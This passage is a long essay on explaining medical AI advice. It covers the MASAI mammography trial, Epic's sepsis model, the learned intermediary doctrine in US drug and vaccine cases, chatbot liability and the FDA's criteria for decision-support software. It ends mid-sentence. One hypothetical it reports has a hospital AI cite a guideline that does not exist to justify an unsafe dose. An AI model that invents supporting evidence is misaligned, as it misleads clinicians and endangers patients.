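The higher detection figures may also include cancers that would never have caused harm. Random assignment should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group, yet after two years of follow-up doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Some of the extra 65 are probably cancers that the radiologists caught one round early, which is the purpose of screening, but others may be harmless. Both kinds raise the share of cancers found at screening. Hernström and colleagues report that the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade cancers still confined to where they began, which makes it less likely that harmless cancers explain the whole difference.

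MASAI is good evidence that radiologists can use a risk score without knowing how the software calculated it, but weaker evidence that they need no explanation at all. The marks showed them where to look, they could check each mark against the image, and the trial had no group that saw scores without marks. At least one radiologist also read each examination. When the software failed on 342 examinations, radiologists went back to the usual method.

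ecancer lists further limits, including that the trial used one make of mammography machine and one AI system, in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. The software was version 1.7.0 of a commercial product, so a hospital that installs a later version has to assume that the results still hold. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to use the method. England is running its own test. According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

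### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's sepsis tool had a larger record than MASAI. That record covered 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

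In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the sepsis prediction tool on nearly 40,000 stays in their hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The tool raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of them had sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case.

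Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had defined sepsis differently, using billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dating the start of the illness to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The accuracy Epic measured was of little use to a doctor who wants a warning, though Singh did not think Epic had miscalculated it.

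Later studies of the same version agreed with the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three of them, covering 922,754 patients or stays, and reached an AUC of 0.65. Results differed greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

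Epic released a redesigned second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it beat the first version at every site.

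The improvement is large, but alerts are still usually wrong. When Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a patient with a score of 30 would have set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. The true accuracy might also be a little lower than these figures, because Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and lab cultures, and an alert may itself lead a doctor to order them.

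By Epic's count, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study found evidence against it.

The episode suggests that a track record can't replace every kind of explanation. A doctor who had seen "antibiotics ordered" in the list of inputs could have guessed, without running a study, that the tool would often be late. A doctor who knew how Epic defined sepsis would have had another reason to doubt it. Doctors can use both facts without understanding how the model combines its inputs.

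### Records from somewhere else

Critics of London's argument object to its comparison with drugs because a drug that works in one hospital usually works in another, whereas a model can fail in a different hospital in the same city. Blackman and Veerapen cite software for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed expert ophthalmologists in development, but poor lighting in a hospital in Thailand made many of the images unusable. Durán and Jongsma themselves accept a version of this point, noting that IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatment, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

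Blackman and Veerapen answer that this is a problem with the model and its training data. People can discover it if the developer is open about both. An explanation of each output might not reveal it, because a wrong answer can come with a sensible-looking explanation.

A hospital that differs from the tested ones should treat a published record of accuracy as a reason to run its own test, which may be expensive and slow. About 3% of the patients in the study by Wong and colleagues had sepsis, so a hospital with a similar share would need some 9,000 patients to see 300 cases. A large health system can do this in a few months, but a small rural hospital may need years. Because the small hospital can't easily build its own record, it has more use for other information, such as which inputs the system uses and which patients it was tested on.

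### Whether a readable model would do as well

The case for opaque tools depends on how much more accurate they are than readable ones. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argues against opaque models in high-stakes decisions, denies that they are necessarily more accurate. In the account Blackman and Veerapen quote, many of the models that look most powerful are fitted too closely to the benchmark data, and a readable model that builds in expert knowledge should be more stable.

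The sepsis tools don't clearly support either side. The first version was a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. People can read such a model, and doctors couldn't read this one only because Epic kept it proprietary. The second version combines many decision trees, which makes it much harder to follow, and it is more accurate. However, Epic also changed the inputs, the definition of sepsis and the use of local data, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the more complicated design.

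People can also notice when a readable model has learned something they would not want to act on. In a well-known example, a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than others, because hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care, which kept them alive. A doctor who used the prediction to decide who could go home would have put patients with asthma in danger.

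London answers that the network accurately predicted who dies under current practice, which is the question it was trained on. On his view, the mistake would be to use it for another question, and testing the decision that doctors will actually make would prevent that mistake. This is correct in principle, but in practice nobody can test a decision that has not occurred to them, and researchers found the asthma rule simply by inspecting the readable version.

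A sensible policy is to ask the developer how well the best readable model did on the same cases. If it was as accurate as the opaque model, there is little reason to accept the opaque one. If the opaque model finds substantially more cancers, choosing the readable one would mean more missed diagnoses.

### Explanations added afterwards

Developers sometimes try to avoid the choice by keeping the opaque model and adding a second program that explains it. This program may produce a heat map, which colours the parts of a scan that most affected the model's answer, or a simple rule that roughly matches the model's answers.

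Durán and Jongsma think using a program to explain the model only moves the problem. Someone who doubts the model because they cannot see how it works has the same reason to doubt the explaining program. Durán and Jongsma still count transparency as one more sign of reliability, but not as a substitute for the others.

The two programs also do not always agree. Suppose a simple rule gives the same answer as the model for 95 patients in 100. For the other five, the rule describes a decision the model did not make. These five will often be unusual patients, for whom a doctor most needs an explanation.

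*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) points out that a heat map can show which part of a chest X-ray influenced a model without showing what the model found there. The map would look the same whether the model had responded to a sign of pneumonia or to an irrelevant texture.

This objection mostly strengthens the case for track records. If the only available explanation is a reconstruction that may not reflect how the AI reached its advice, the choice is between that and a measured record of accuracy. A heat map can still help by showing a radiologist where to look, as the marks in MASAI did, because the radiologist can then judge that area independently.

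### Reasons as a means of contesting a decision

The discussion so far covers explanations used to catch errors or to decide how far to trust a tool, but a person may also want reasons in order to object.

If a lender's model is right about 99% of applicants, it makes about 100 mistakes among 10,000 of them. A refused applicant can't tell from the 99% whether the refusal is one of those mistakes, and has no way to argue that it is. The record can satisfy the lender, which cares about results across all applicants, but not an applicant who has only one application.

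In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people subject to an institution's decisions have a moral right to an explanation, because they have an interest in "informed self-advocacy". They need to know the rules to plan for them, and later to correct mistakes and hold somebody responsible.

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract of €10 a month after an automated credit check (Case C-203/22). The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the company's interest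 in secrecy.

The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company can do this even with a model that nobody understands, by changing one input and running the model again. If removing a late payment turns a refusal into an acceptance, a customer who never paid late knows what to dispute. The method shows which facts mattered, but the company still has to justify why they should matter.

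Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people when a decision significantly and adversely affects them and the decision-maker relied on certain high-risk AI systems. The explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's duties for such systems take effect in stages.

The need to challenge the advice varies among the four cases. In case A, further tests will clear a woman whom a radiologist calls back needlessly, so she doesn't need to dispute the software's advice. People who lose out under the policy in case D have no such test. Being able to challenge the reasons may be their only protection, and even a good record on other policies would not give them that.

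### Results that are correct but not understood

In mathematics, people can be almost certain that a result is true without understanding why. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match, using a computer to check well over a thousand arrangements that no one could realistically have checked by hand. Mathematicians argued for years about whether to accept the proof. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof-checking program had verified step by step, which removed nearly all doubt. The proof still does little to explain why four colours are enough.

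AI can produce long proofs that a computer checks. Someone who only wants to know whether a statement is true can rely on such a proof without reading it, provided that the formal statement expresses what they meant. The check is better evidence than any track record because it confirms the particular case, while a track record gives only a success rate for similar ones.

Many mathematicians want more than correct solutions. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists accept that AI can now solve major problems. They object to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because they see solutions as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

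A similar concern led STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, to require that every 2027 submission include a video in which an author explains the work. The programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

The difference between using a result and building on it also exists outside mathematics. A patient can benefit from lithium without knowing why it works, but knowing the mechanism would greatly help a chemist who wants a safer drug with the same effect. The official in case D is in the chemist's position as soon as circumstances change. If the budget falls by a third halfway through the plan, somebody has to know which parts can go ahead without the lost money.

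## Who the explanation is owed to: the learned intermediary doctrine

When a recommendation needs an explanation, someone must decide who should receive it. The patient usually has the most at stake but may be unable to use information that a doctor could act on immediately.

For about sixty years, American courts hearing lawsuits over prescription drugs have had to decide whom the manufacturer must warn. A manufacturer normally has to warn its product's users about the dangers it knows of. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug can warn the doctor instead and leave the doctor to warn the patient. The doctrine concerns warnings rather than explanations, but the courts' reasons for it and for its exceptions help show who should get an explanation of AI advice.

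### How the doctrine began

The phrase "learned intermediary" comes from *Sterling Drug, Inc., a Corp. v. Maxine F. Cornish* (1967), a ruling by the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, on Aralen, a drug that doctors widely prescribed for arthritis. In a small percentage of patients it destroyed cells in the retina, and nobody could tell in advance which ones. Maxine Cornish took it daily for about four years, until December 1962, and it permanently damaged her sight.

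The company argued that it had no duty to warn about such a rare reaction. Some courts had accepted that argument for products sold in shops, partly because a warning about an ingredient doesn't help buyers who don't know they are allergic to it. The judges thought a prescription drug was different, since a doctor who knows the symptoms can watch for them. They saw "an excellent chance that injury to the patient can be avoided" if the doctor is properly informed, especially when the damage comes on slowly.

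In 1960 the company added the risk of retinal damage to a product card that its sales representatives gave to doctors, but the jury heard evidence that doctors did not regularly consult these cards. The company did not write to all doctors until January 1963, a month after Cornish had stopped taking the drug. It also blamed her doctors for not keeping up with the medical literature. The court replied that if the company had failed to make reasonable efforts to warn the doctors, it was liable whatever they had done. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that mentions a known weakness only on page 40 of a technical manual has a weak claim to have warned anyone about it.

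Judge John Minor Wisdom gave the best-known defence of the doctrine in the Fifth Circuit's *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974). Prescription drugs are complex and affect people differently. The manufacturer knows only the drug, but the doctor is trained to understand the drug and also knows the patient, so the doctor can weigh the benefits against the dangers for that person. A doctor can also fit the warning to the patient, for instance by arranging early eye tests for a bus driver about to start taking Aralen.

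Other courts added practical reasons. Pharmacists used to dispense pills from bulk containers, so manufacturers had no easy way to get a leaflet to the patient. Some judges also feared that warning patients directly would undermine their trust in their doctors.

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors that publishes influential summaries of US law, included the doctrine in section 6(d) of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. Under that section, a manufacturer must reasonably warn health-care providers who are "in a position to reduce the risks of harm". If it knows, or has reason to know, that they won't be, it must warn the patient. A doctor therefore counts as a learned intermediary only if they can act on the warning.

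According to Reed Smith, a law firm that defends manufacturers, every US state has now adopted the doctrine in some form, and many courts apply it to medical devices as well as drugs.

### When the manufacturer has to warn the patient

The clearest exception comes from mass vaccination. In March 1963 Glynn Davis, a healthy 39-year-old, took an oral polio vaccine at a public clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. Within a month he had symptoms of polio, and he remained paralysed from the waist down. The town had no doctor, so a pharmacist ran the clinic. Wyeth, the manufacturer, had described the risk on an insert packed with each bottle of 100 doses, but the pharmacist had not read it, and the posters that persuaded Davis to go mentioned no danger.

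In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), the Ninth Circuit ruled that Wyeth should have made sure warnings reached the people taking its polio vaccine, because no doctor was weighing the risk for each of them. Wyeth objected that the risk was less than one in a million doses. The court compared it with the risk of going without the vaccine. Health officials expected about 0.9 polio cases that year per million people over 20, so for an adult like Davis the two risks were about equal, and even a tiny risk can matter to someone's choice when the benefit is just as small.

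One judge dissented because Wyeth had told the local medical society about the danger, and the society had decided to go ahead. The majority answered that the society could not make that choice for everyone who came.

*Reyes* extended this exception. In 1970 a nurse at a county clinic in Texas gave the same kind of vaccine to eight-month-old Anita Reyes, who developed polio about two weeks later. The nurse had read Wyeth's warning, but the clinic's nurses did not pass such warnings on to parents. Anita's mother, whose first language was Spanish, signed a release form that contained no warning.

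Wyeth said it had played no part in running the clinic and did not know how the staff gave out the vaccine. The court decided that Wyeth should have known, since one of its own expert witnesses testified that the industry knew most people received the vaccine at mass events or county clinics. A manufacturer can't rely on a doctor's judgement when it has good reason to know that no doctor is making one.

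Massachusetts made another exception for contraceptive pills. Carole MacDonald was 26 when her gynaecologist prescribed them in 1973, and three years later a stroke left her permanently disabled. The pill dispenser carried a warning about "abnormal blood clotting which can be fatal", and a booklet mentioned damage to the brain, but neither used the word "stroke". MacDonald testified that she would not have taken the pills if she had known stroke was a risk. The jury found that the manufacturer, Ortho, had adequately warned her doctor but not her.

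The trial judge set the verdict aside, and the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts' *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1985) restored it. The court gave several reasons for treating the pill differently from other drugs:

- Healthy women choose the pill over other contraceptives, and the doctor plays a fairly passive part in the decision.
- A woman on the pill may see the doctor only once a year and cannot remember everything the doctor said.
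- The FDA already required manufacturers to give written information to women on the pill, so Ortho clearly could reach them.

The court also held that following the FDA's labelling rules did not prove that the warning was good enough. Justice O'Connor dissented, arguing that a doctor still has to judge whether the pill suits the patient. He added that nearly every other court had kept the ordinary rule for contraceptive pills, so the ruling is more an example of how far a court may go than of usual practice.

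MacDonald's case matters for AI because it shows that what a warning conveys depends on who reads it. A gynaecologist who reads "abnormal blood clotting" thinks of strokes, but many patients do not.

### Advertising and the doctor's role

Courts disagree most about drugs that manufacturers advertise to the public. Wyeth promoted Norplant, a contraceptive that a doctor implants under the skin of the arm, on television and in magazines such as *Glamour* and *Cosmopolitan*. Women who sued said the advertisements praised Norplant's convenience without mentioning any dangers, such as pain and scarring from its removal.

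In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), the Supreme Court of New Jersey held, five to two, that a company that advertises a drug to patients also has to warn them. The majority thought that advertising undercut most of the old reasons for the doctrine. A manufacturer that pays for television campaigns can hardly say that it has no way of reaching patients, and one that urges them to request a product by name has already involved itself in their discussions with their doctors. The court also cited a 1997 FDA survey of 1,000 patients, in which only a third had heard from their doctors about dangerous side effects. Courts will still presume that a company's warnings were adequate if it followed the FDA's rules, unless the patient proves otherwise.

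Few courts have followed New Jersey. In 1999 the Fifth Circuit, applying Texas law, kept the doctrine for the same implant. Shook, Hardy & Bacon (2007), another defence firm, knew of no court other than New Jersey's that had adopted the advertising exception.

In *Centocor, Inc. v. Patricia Hamilton and Thomas Hamilton* (2012), the Supreme Court of Texas declined to apply an exception to the doctrine for advertising aimed at patients. Patricia Hamilton had Crohn's disease, and her doctor discussed the options with her before prescribing Remicade. After a nurse had started the first infusion, Hamilton watched a video from the manufacturer. It did not mention lupus-like syndrome, a side effect she later said she had developed. A jury sided with her, and the trial court awarded about $4.6 million.

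The Texas court overturned the award, holding that the manufacturer owed its warnings to her doctors and that she had no evidence a better warning would have changed their decision to prescribe. Her case was a poor test of the New Jersey exception because she had agreed to the drug before she saw the video. Mondaq's *Direct to Consumer Advertising and the Learned Intermediary Doctrine* notes that the court left room for exceptions in later cases.

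West Virginia went further than New Jersey in *State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson v. Karl* (2007), when its highest court refused to adopt the doctrine at all, partly because of drug advertising and changes in the doctor-patient relationship. In 2016 the state's legislature overrode the decision with a statute that gave manufacturers the defence.

The disagreement is understandable, because advertising reduces the doctor's role but patients still need a doctor to prescribe the drug. At the vaccine clinics, by contrast, nobody filled the doctor's role.

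The cases suggest that information should go to whoever can use it to prevent harm, and that the manufacturer has to inform the user directly when no intermediary can use it that way. Training alone does not make an intermediary able to do so. The nurse in *Reyes* had read the warning, but her job was to vaccinate everyone who came, not to decide whether the vaccine suited each child.

### What a better warning would have changed

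Even when a manufacturer gives a doctor a poor warning, the patient has to prove that the warning caused the injury. In Florida, for example, patients who sue over a medical device must show that the doctor would not have used it if adequately warned. Hamilton lost in Texas for a similar reason.

California's Supreme Court took a broader view in *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), a case about a machine for electroconvulsive therapy. It kept the doctrine and applied it to devices, but gave patients a second way to prove causation, as Xu (2026) explains in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, an article on liability for medical AI. The patient can show that the doctor would have passed on the stronger warning and that a sensible person in the patient's position would have refused the treatment after hearing it. The patient can win even if the doctor would have recommended the treatment anyway.

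The California approach fits AI advice better. Suppose the software in case B proposes a demanding treatment plan for a patient of 85, and the developer knows it tested the software on almost nobody over 80. The specialist might still think the plan is the best option, but the patient, if told about the gap in testing, might reasonably choose a gentler treatment that doctors understand better. If the developer discloses only what would change the specialist's mind, it will leave out information the patient could have used.

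### AI behind the clinician and AI that advises patients

Etkin and Joralemon apply the doctrine to two uses of AI. When AI is built into a clinic's software and a clinician decides what to do with its output, the doctrine may protect the developer from claims that it failed to warn patients. When a chatbot advises a patient with no clinician involved, the developer loses that protection, because courts have consistently held that a manufacturer must warn the user directly if there is no learned intermediary.

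Suppose the clinic's software makes the same mistake as the chatbot and finds no interaction between Paxlovid and verapamil. The prescriber probably knows that the ritonavir in Paxlovid affects many other medicines, and can check verapamil. If the software lists the medicines it checked, the prescriber can also see at once if verapamil is missing, for example because another hospital prescribed it and the software never received that record.

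The same list would be little help to a patient at home, who doesn't know that ritonavir matters. The patient needs to be told that some heart medicines can cause dangerously low blood pressure when taken with Paxlovid, and advised to ask a pharmacist before taking the first dose. The Massachusetts court required a similar written warning for contraceptive pills, covering the nature, seriousness and likelihood of the harm and advising the patient to ask a doctor for a fuller explanation.

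A standard notice that the chatbot can make mistakes falls well short of that because it doesn't identify any danger. Even advice to see a doctor may do little by itself. The New Jersey court cited research finding that people often took such advice in drug advertisements as reassurance that their condition was treatable.

Paxlovid needs a prescription, so a professional usually reviews the patient's request for the drug, but may not see the advice an AI gave the patient. A patient who has already heard that Paxlovid and verapamil are safe together may not mention taking verapamil, and the prescriber can't correct an answer without knowing about it.

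Etkin and Joralemon therefore suggest that clinicians ask every patient whether they have used a chatbot for advice about their medicines or symptoms. Clinicians already have to ask what patients are taking, but that leaves out medicines a patient has stopped, or is thinking of starting, because of a chatbot. Patients rarely volunteer this kind of information. In studies of herbal and similar remedies, patients told their clinicians only about a third of the time. The suggested duty would come from ordinary malpractice law, which covers what a careful doctor would ask, rather than from the learned intermediary doctrine.

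The pharmacist could also catch the mistake, and pharmacists often check for interactions. But Reed Smith cites rulings in several states that pharmacists generally have no legal duty to warn customers about a drug's risks. An Arkansas court, for instance, reasoned that patients must look to the physician.

Many people are exposed to this kind of error. In a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults that Etkin and Joralemon cite, 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those users had changed their medication because of it. The study that asked about Paxlovid found that nearly three quarters of the chatbot's answers about drugs were incomplete or wrong. That study is also from 2024, and current models probably do much better, so the figure doesn't estimate their error rate, but it is a reason to test them.

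### When the clinician is there only on paper

Some arrangements fall between the two. Utah is running a pilot in which an AI platform called Doctronic renews prescriptions. A doctor originally chose the medicine, but perhaps nobody reconsiders it when the AI renews it. The patient's position then resembles that of MacDonald, who had a year's supply of pills and little chance to ask questions, although the pilot covers only a set list of medicines and excludes controlled drugs.

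Xu describes an imaginary clinic where a chatbot sorts mental-health patients by risk. Staff are supposed to supervise it, but the clinic sends them only the cases that the chatbot rates above a certain level, and over the past year they have accepted 99% of its "low-risk" ratings. Many patients therefore receive its advice much as Anita Reyes received her vaccine, without a clinician's individual judgment.

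The high acceptance rate does not prove that the staff are careless, since careful staff would also accept 99% of the ratings if 99% were right. The clinic could test this by having staff assess a sample of low-risk cases without the chatbot's rating and comparing their decisions. A developer that learns of such an arrangement has a weak claim to be relying on the clinicians' judgement, because Wyeth lost on the same point.

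### Which law covers a chatbot

It is unclear which legal theory applies when no clinician stands between the AI and the person it advises. The best-known ruling is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed the case to continue despite the disclaimers in the company's terms of service, and held that a chatbot can count as a product in a defective-design claim. The parties settled in January 2026, before any appeals court had reviewed the ruling.

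The ruling may not help the patient who takes verapamil. The court's reasoning covered defects in the app, not the ideas and expressions in its conversations, and a wrong answer about two medicines looks more like an expression. A lawyer could argue that a chatbot is defectively designed if it answers questions about drug interactions without checking a database of them. Courts have not yet settled this question.

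The doctrine is American. Xu notes that EU legal systems have no exact equivalent, although the EU's revised Product Liability Directive now expressly covers software, including AI.

### Whether a doctor can mediate advice that nobody can explain

Judge Wisdom's defence of the doctrine assumes that the doctor understands both the patient and the drug. A doctor using an opaque AI model knows the patient but not the basis of the model's advice, so some scholars doubt that this doctor is a learned intermediary.

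Duffourc and Gerke (2024), in *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era*, argue that users who can't see how an AI reached a recommendation may find it difficult or impossible to spot and correct its errors. They also worry that injured patients will have nobody to sue. If the system worked as designed and its maker followed the safety rules, it may be impossible to trace the injury to anyone's fault.

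Tschider (2025) argues in *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries* that judges may deny patients compensation because they wrongly assume that FDA oversight and the doctor's expertise were adequate protection.

Xu more broadly questions the doctrine's presumption that the doctor is better placed than the manufacturer to judge the risk to a particular patient. When a language model invents evidence for its recommendation, a busy doctor may be less able than the developer to notice. In Xu's example, a hospital's AI recommends the full dose of apixaban, a blood thinner, for an 82-year-old patient and cites a guideline that does not exist. The doctor approves the dose, and the patient has a severe haemorrhage.

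Defenders have a good answer to part of this, which is that doctors can use a drug safely without knowing how it works, as they do with lithium. In *Sterling*, nobody could predict which patients would lose their sight, but a doctor who knew of the risk could have looked for early signs. Doctors can likewise watch for an opaque model's known weaknesses if the developer discloses them. The doctrine protects only manufacturers that warn doctors adequately, so it should not protect a developer that hides a known weakness.

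Patients would not necessarily benefit if developers had to inform them directly. *The Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (Girod, 2007) defends the doctrine as an efficient way to protect patients, against critics who see it as a relic of paternalistic medicine. Few patients could use a table of a model's error rates by age and kidney function, but a specialist could.

This defence works when the doctor can find the error without knowing how the model reasoned, as with apixaban. Under the prescribing information, doctors should halve the dose if a patient meets at least two of three conditions: age 80 or more, weight 60 kg or less, and a creatinine level (a measure of kidney function) of 1.5 mg/dL or more. Xu's patient meets all three conditions, with a weight of 58 kg and a creatinine level of 1.7 mg/dL. A doctor who knows the rule or looks it up can correct the AI in less than a minute.

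The critics are right when the doctor has no such check. If the clinic allows five minutes for each patient, the doctor may have no time to look up the rule. In case B there may be no rule to look up. The specialist can tell whether the plan contains an obvious danger, but not whether it is the best plan.

The same doctor can therefore be a learned intermediary for one recommendation and not for another. When the FDA decides which software to regulate as a medical device, it similarly asks whether a professional can independently review the basis of a recommendation.

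### Where the comparison with warnings fails

A warning describes a known risk of a product and is the same for every user. An explanation helps someone judge one piece of advice. If a developer truthfully warns that 2% of its chatbot's answers about drug interactions are wrong, a pharmacist might decide to check every answer, but the warning doesn't show which ones are wrong. If the chatbot explains an answer by saying that ritonavir has no effect on the breakdown of verapamil, the pharmacist can reject that answer immediately.

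The general warning may be more useful to a patient who cannot judge the chemistry, as long as it includes whom to ask. The legal comparison therefore fits patients using a chatbot better than professionals trying to judge a particular recommendation.

The developer's knowledge is also different. The *Davis* court held that Wyeth's duty to warn of the vaccine's danger began once experience had revealed it. A chatbot's developer may know that the chatbot sometimes misses drug interactions without knowing that it has just missed one. The developer can still warn about the pattern, and should update the warning as evidence comes in. Hospitals that kept using the first version of Epic's sepsis tool would have benefited from such an update.

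The doctrine also identifies who should receive a warning, but gives little guidance on how much help that person needs to make a good decision. A manufacturer that has properly warned the doctor has generally done its duty, even if the doctor never tells the patient, who then has to rely on malpractice and consent law. The doctrine can help designers of AI advice decide who should receive an explanation, but it is a poor test of whether the explanation is sufficient.

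Finally, a warning usually makes people more careful, but an explanation can make them less careful. The doctor in Xu's example approved the wrong dose of apixaban after reading a well-written justification for it. If the screen had shown only the dose, the doctor might have looked up the rule.

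## What a professional must be able to review before relying on a model

US device law sets a more definite standard than the law of warnings for how much explanation a professional needs. In December 2016 Congress excluded some software from the legal definition of a medical device, provided that a health professional can independently review the basis of its recommendations. The FDA explained how it interprets that condition in guidance dated 29 January 2026. The guidance is not binding, but it includes dozens of examples.

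### The four criteria

Decision-support software falls outside the device definition only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or published guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease, and does not replace or direct the professional's judgement.
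4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Only the fourth criterion is about explanation. The radiologist in case A can check every mark against the mammogram, but the software is still a device because it analyses an image.

### What the developer should provide

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends four kinds of information, though developers may use another approach that achieves the same result.

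- **Intended use.** The developer states the software's purpose, which professionals should use it and for which patients.
- **Inputs.** The developer lists the medical information the software needs and explains how staff should obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data must be.
- **Development and validation.** The developer describes in plain language the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies. A doctor should be able to tell whether the data resemble their own patients.
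- **Knowns and unknowns about this patient.** The software reports anything that might affect the recommendation, such as a missing or unexpected value.

A developer can write most of the first three items once, but the fourth has to come with each recommendation. In one of the FDA's examples, software tracks how many steps a patient with chronic lung disease walks each day and suggests follow-up options. It compares the patient with similar people in its database and points out days with no step data. A doctor who sees ten days without data can ask, before ordering a scan, whether the patient stopped wearing the tracker.

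The FDA expects the doctor to see how the software's logic applied to the patient, for example which criteria in a guideline the patient meets, but the doctor doesn't have to follow the computation. How the logic applied is easy to show when the software implements a guideline. A neural network may have no such criteria, in which case its developer can offer only the after-the-fact explanations discussed earlier.

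### An example that passes

The FDA's first example for the fourth criterion is software for patients with end-stage kidney disease. It reads the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details from the patient's record, then lists treatment options based on practice guidelines. It passes for these reasons:

- The developer clearly identifies the intended use, the user and the patients. The decision is not urgent, and the professional should have the time and training to understand the guidelines.
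- The developer identifies the inputs and sets quality requirements, so that the software can extract the right information from the record.
- The developer describes in plain language how it built and validated the algorithm, and names the guidelines. Those guidelines contain enough information about how experts developed them and which clinical studies support the treatments.
- Each recommendation comes with a description of how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria. The software also indicates whether any expected information was missing.

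Suppose the software lists a transplant as an option but reports that a recent blood test is missing. A kidney specialist can open the guideline, compare its criteria with the patient's details and order the test. If the software has misread the patient's age, the specialist will probably notice.

The software here only has to apply a guideline, and experts have already published the reasoning behind it. The specialist in case B has no guideline for the patient's combination of diseases. Even if the software described its inputs and development data perfectly, the specialist would have no published reasoning to compare with the plan.

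### Two examples that fail

Two other examples in the FDA guidance are almost the same product. Both rank approved drugs by analysing clinical study results, using the patient's diagnosis and demographic details, but the one for cancer passes and the one for depression fails.

The cancer software gives the doctor the full study reports, a short summary of each study's strength, and the basis for the ranking. It also identifies the studies that best match the patient and shows the drugs' label warnings. The depression software does not provide the full reports, identify the closest studies or show the warnings. Its user knows which facts went in and which drug ranked first, but has little way to tell whether the ranking makes sense for this patient.

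The other failure is software that suggests what to do after a mammogram. It reads the radiologist's report instead of the image, and its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. The FDA finds three gaps:

- The doctor can't tell which information the software takes from the record or the report.
- The developer gives no details about whether the development and validation data were independent, such as how the cases were spread across clinics or how dense the women's breasts were.
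- The doctor can't tell which variables most influenced the recommendation.

The FDA does not consider a large number of past cases enough if the doctor can't tell whether they resemble the present one. The software may still be accurate, but the doctor can't judge that.

### How the requirement changes with the task

Small changes to a product can move it out of the group that the FDA leaves alone.

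| Software that the FDA does not intend to regulate | Change that brings it back under oversight |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | It predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| The same software | It also uses genetic variants with no established relevance |
| Chooses a care pathway for chronic low back pain | The pain is acute and follows an injury |
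| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | It predicts death during the operation from near real-time measurements |

The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional probably won't have time to review the basis for its advice. Better documentation can't fix this. The FDA lists software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as a device, and Epic's sepsis tool seems to fit that description.

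The FDA adds that urgency makes people more likely to rely too much on automated suggestions. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, an analysis by Cooley, a law firm that advises developers, points out that the FDA's only citation for this is a 2004 aeronautics paper, and that doctors routinely make urgent decisions. The criticism of the evidence is fair, but a doctor with three minutes can't read a validation study, whether or not urgency increases overreliance.

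A doctor can't review a recommendation based on genetic variants whose meaning for this use nobody has established, even if the software displays every variant. The FDA makes the same point about transplant software that uses data sources not "well-understood and accepted" for the stated use.

According to Cooley, the FDA's 2022 guidance required software to offer more than one option. Now the FDA tolerates a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate, for example a specific antibiotic chosen from the patient's symptoms and earlier treatment. This software still fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it. The change is sensible, since adding poor options to a list doesn't help a doctor think, but the doctor still needs to know what the software ruled out. In case B, it may be impossible to say that only one plan is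 appropriate.

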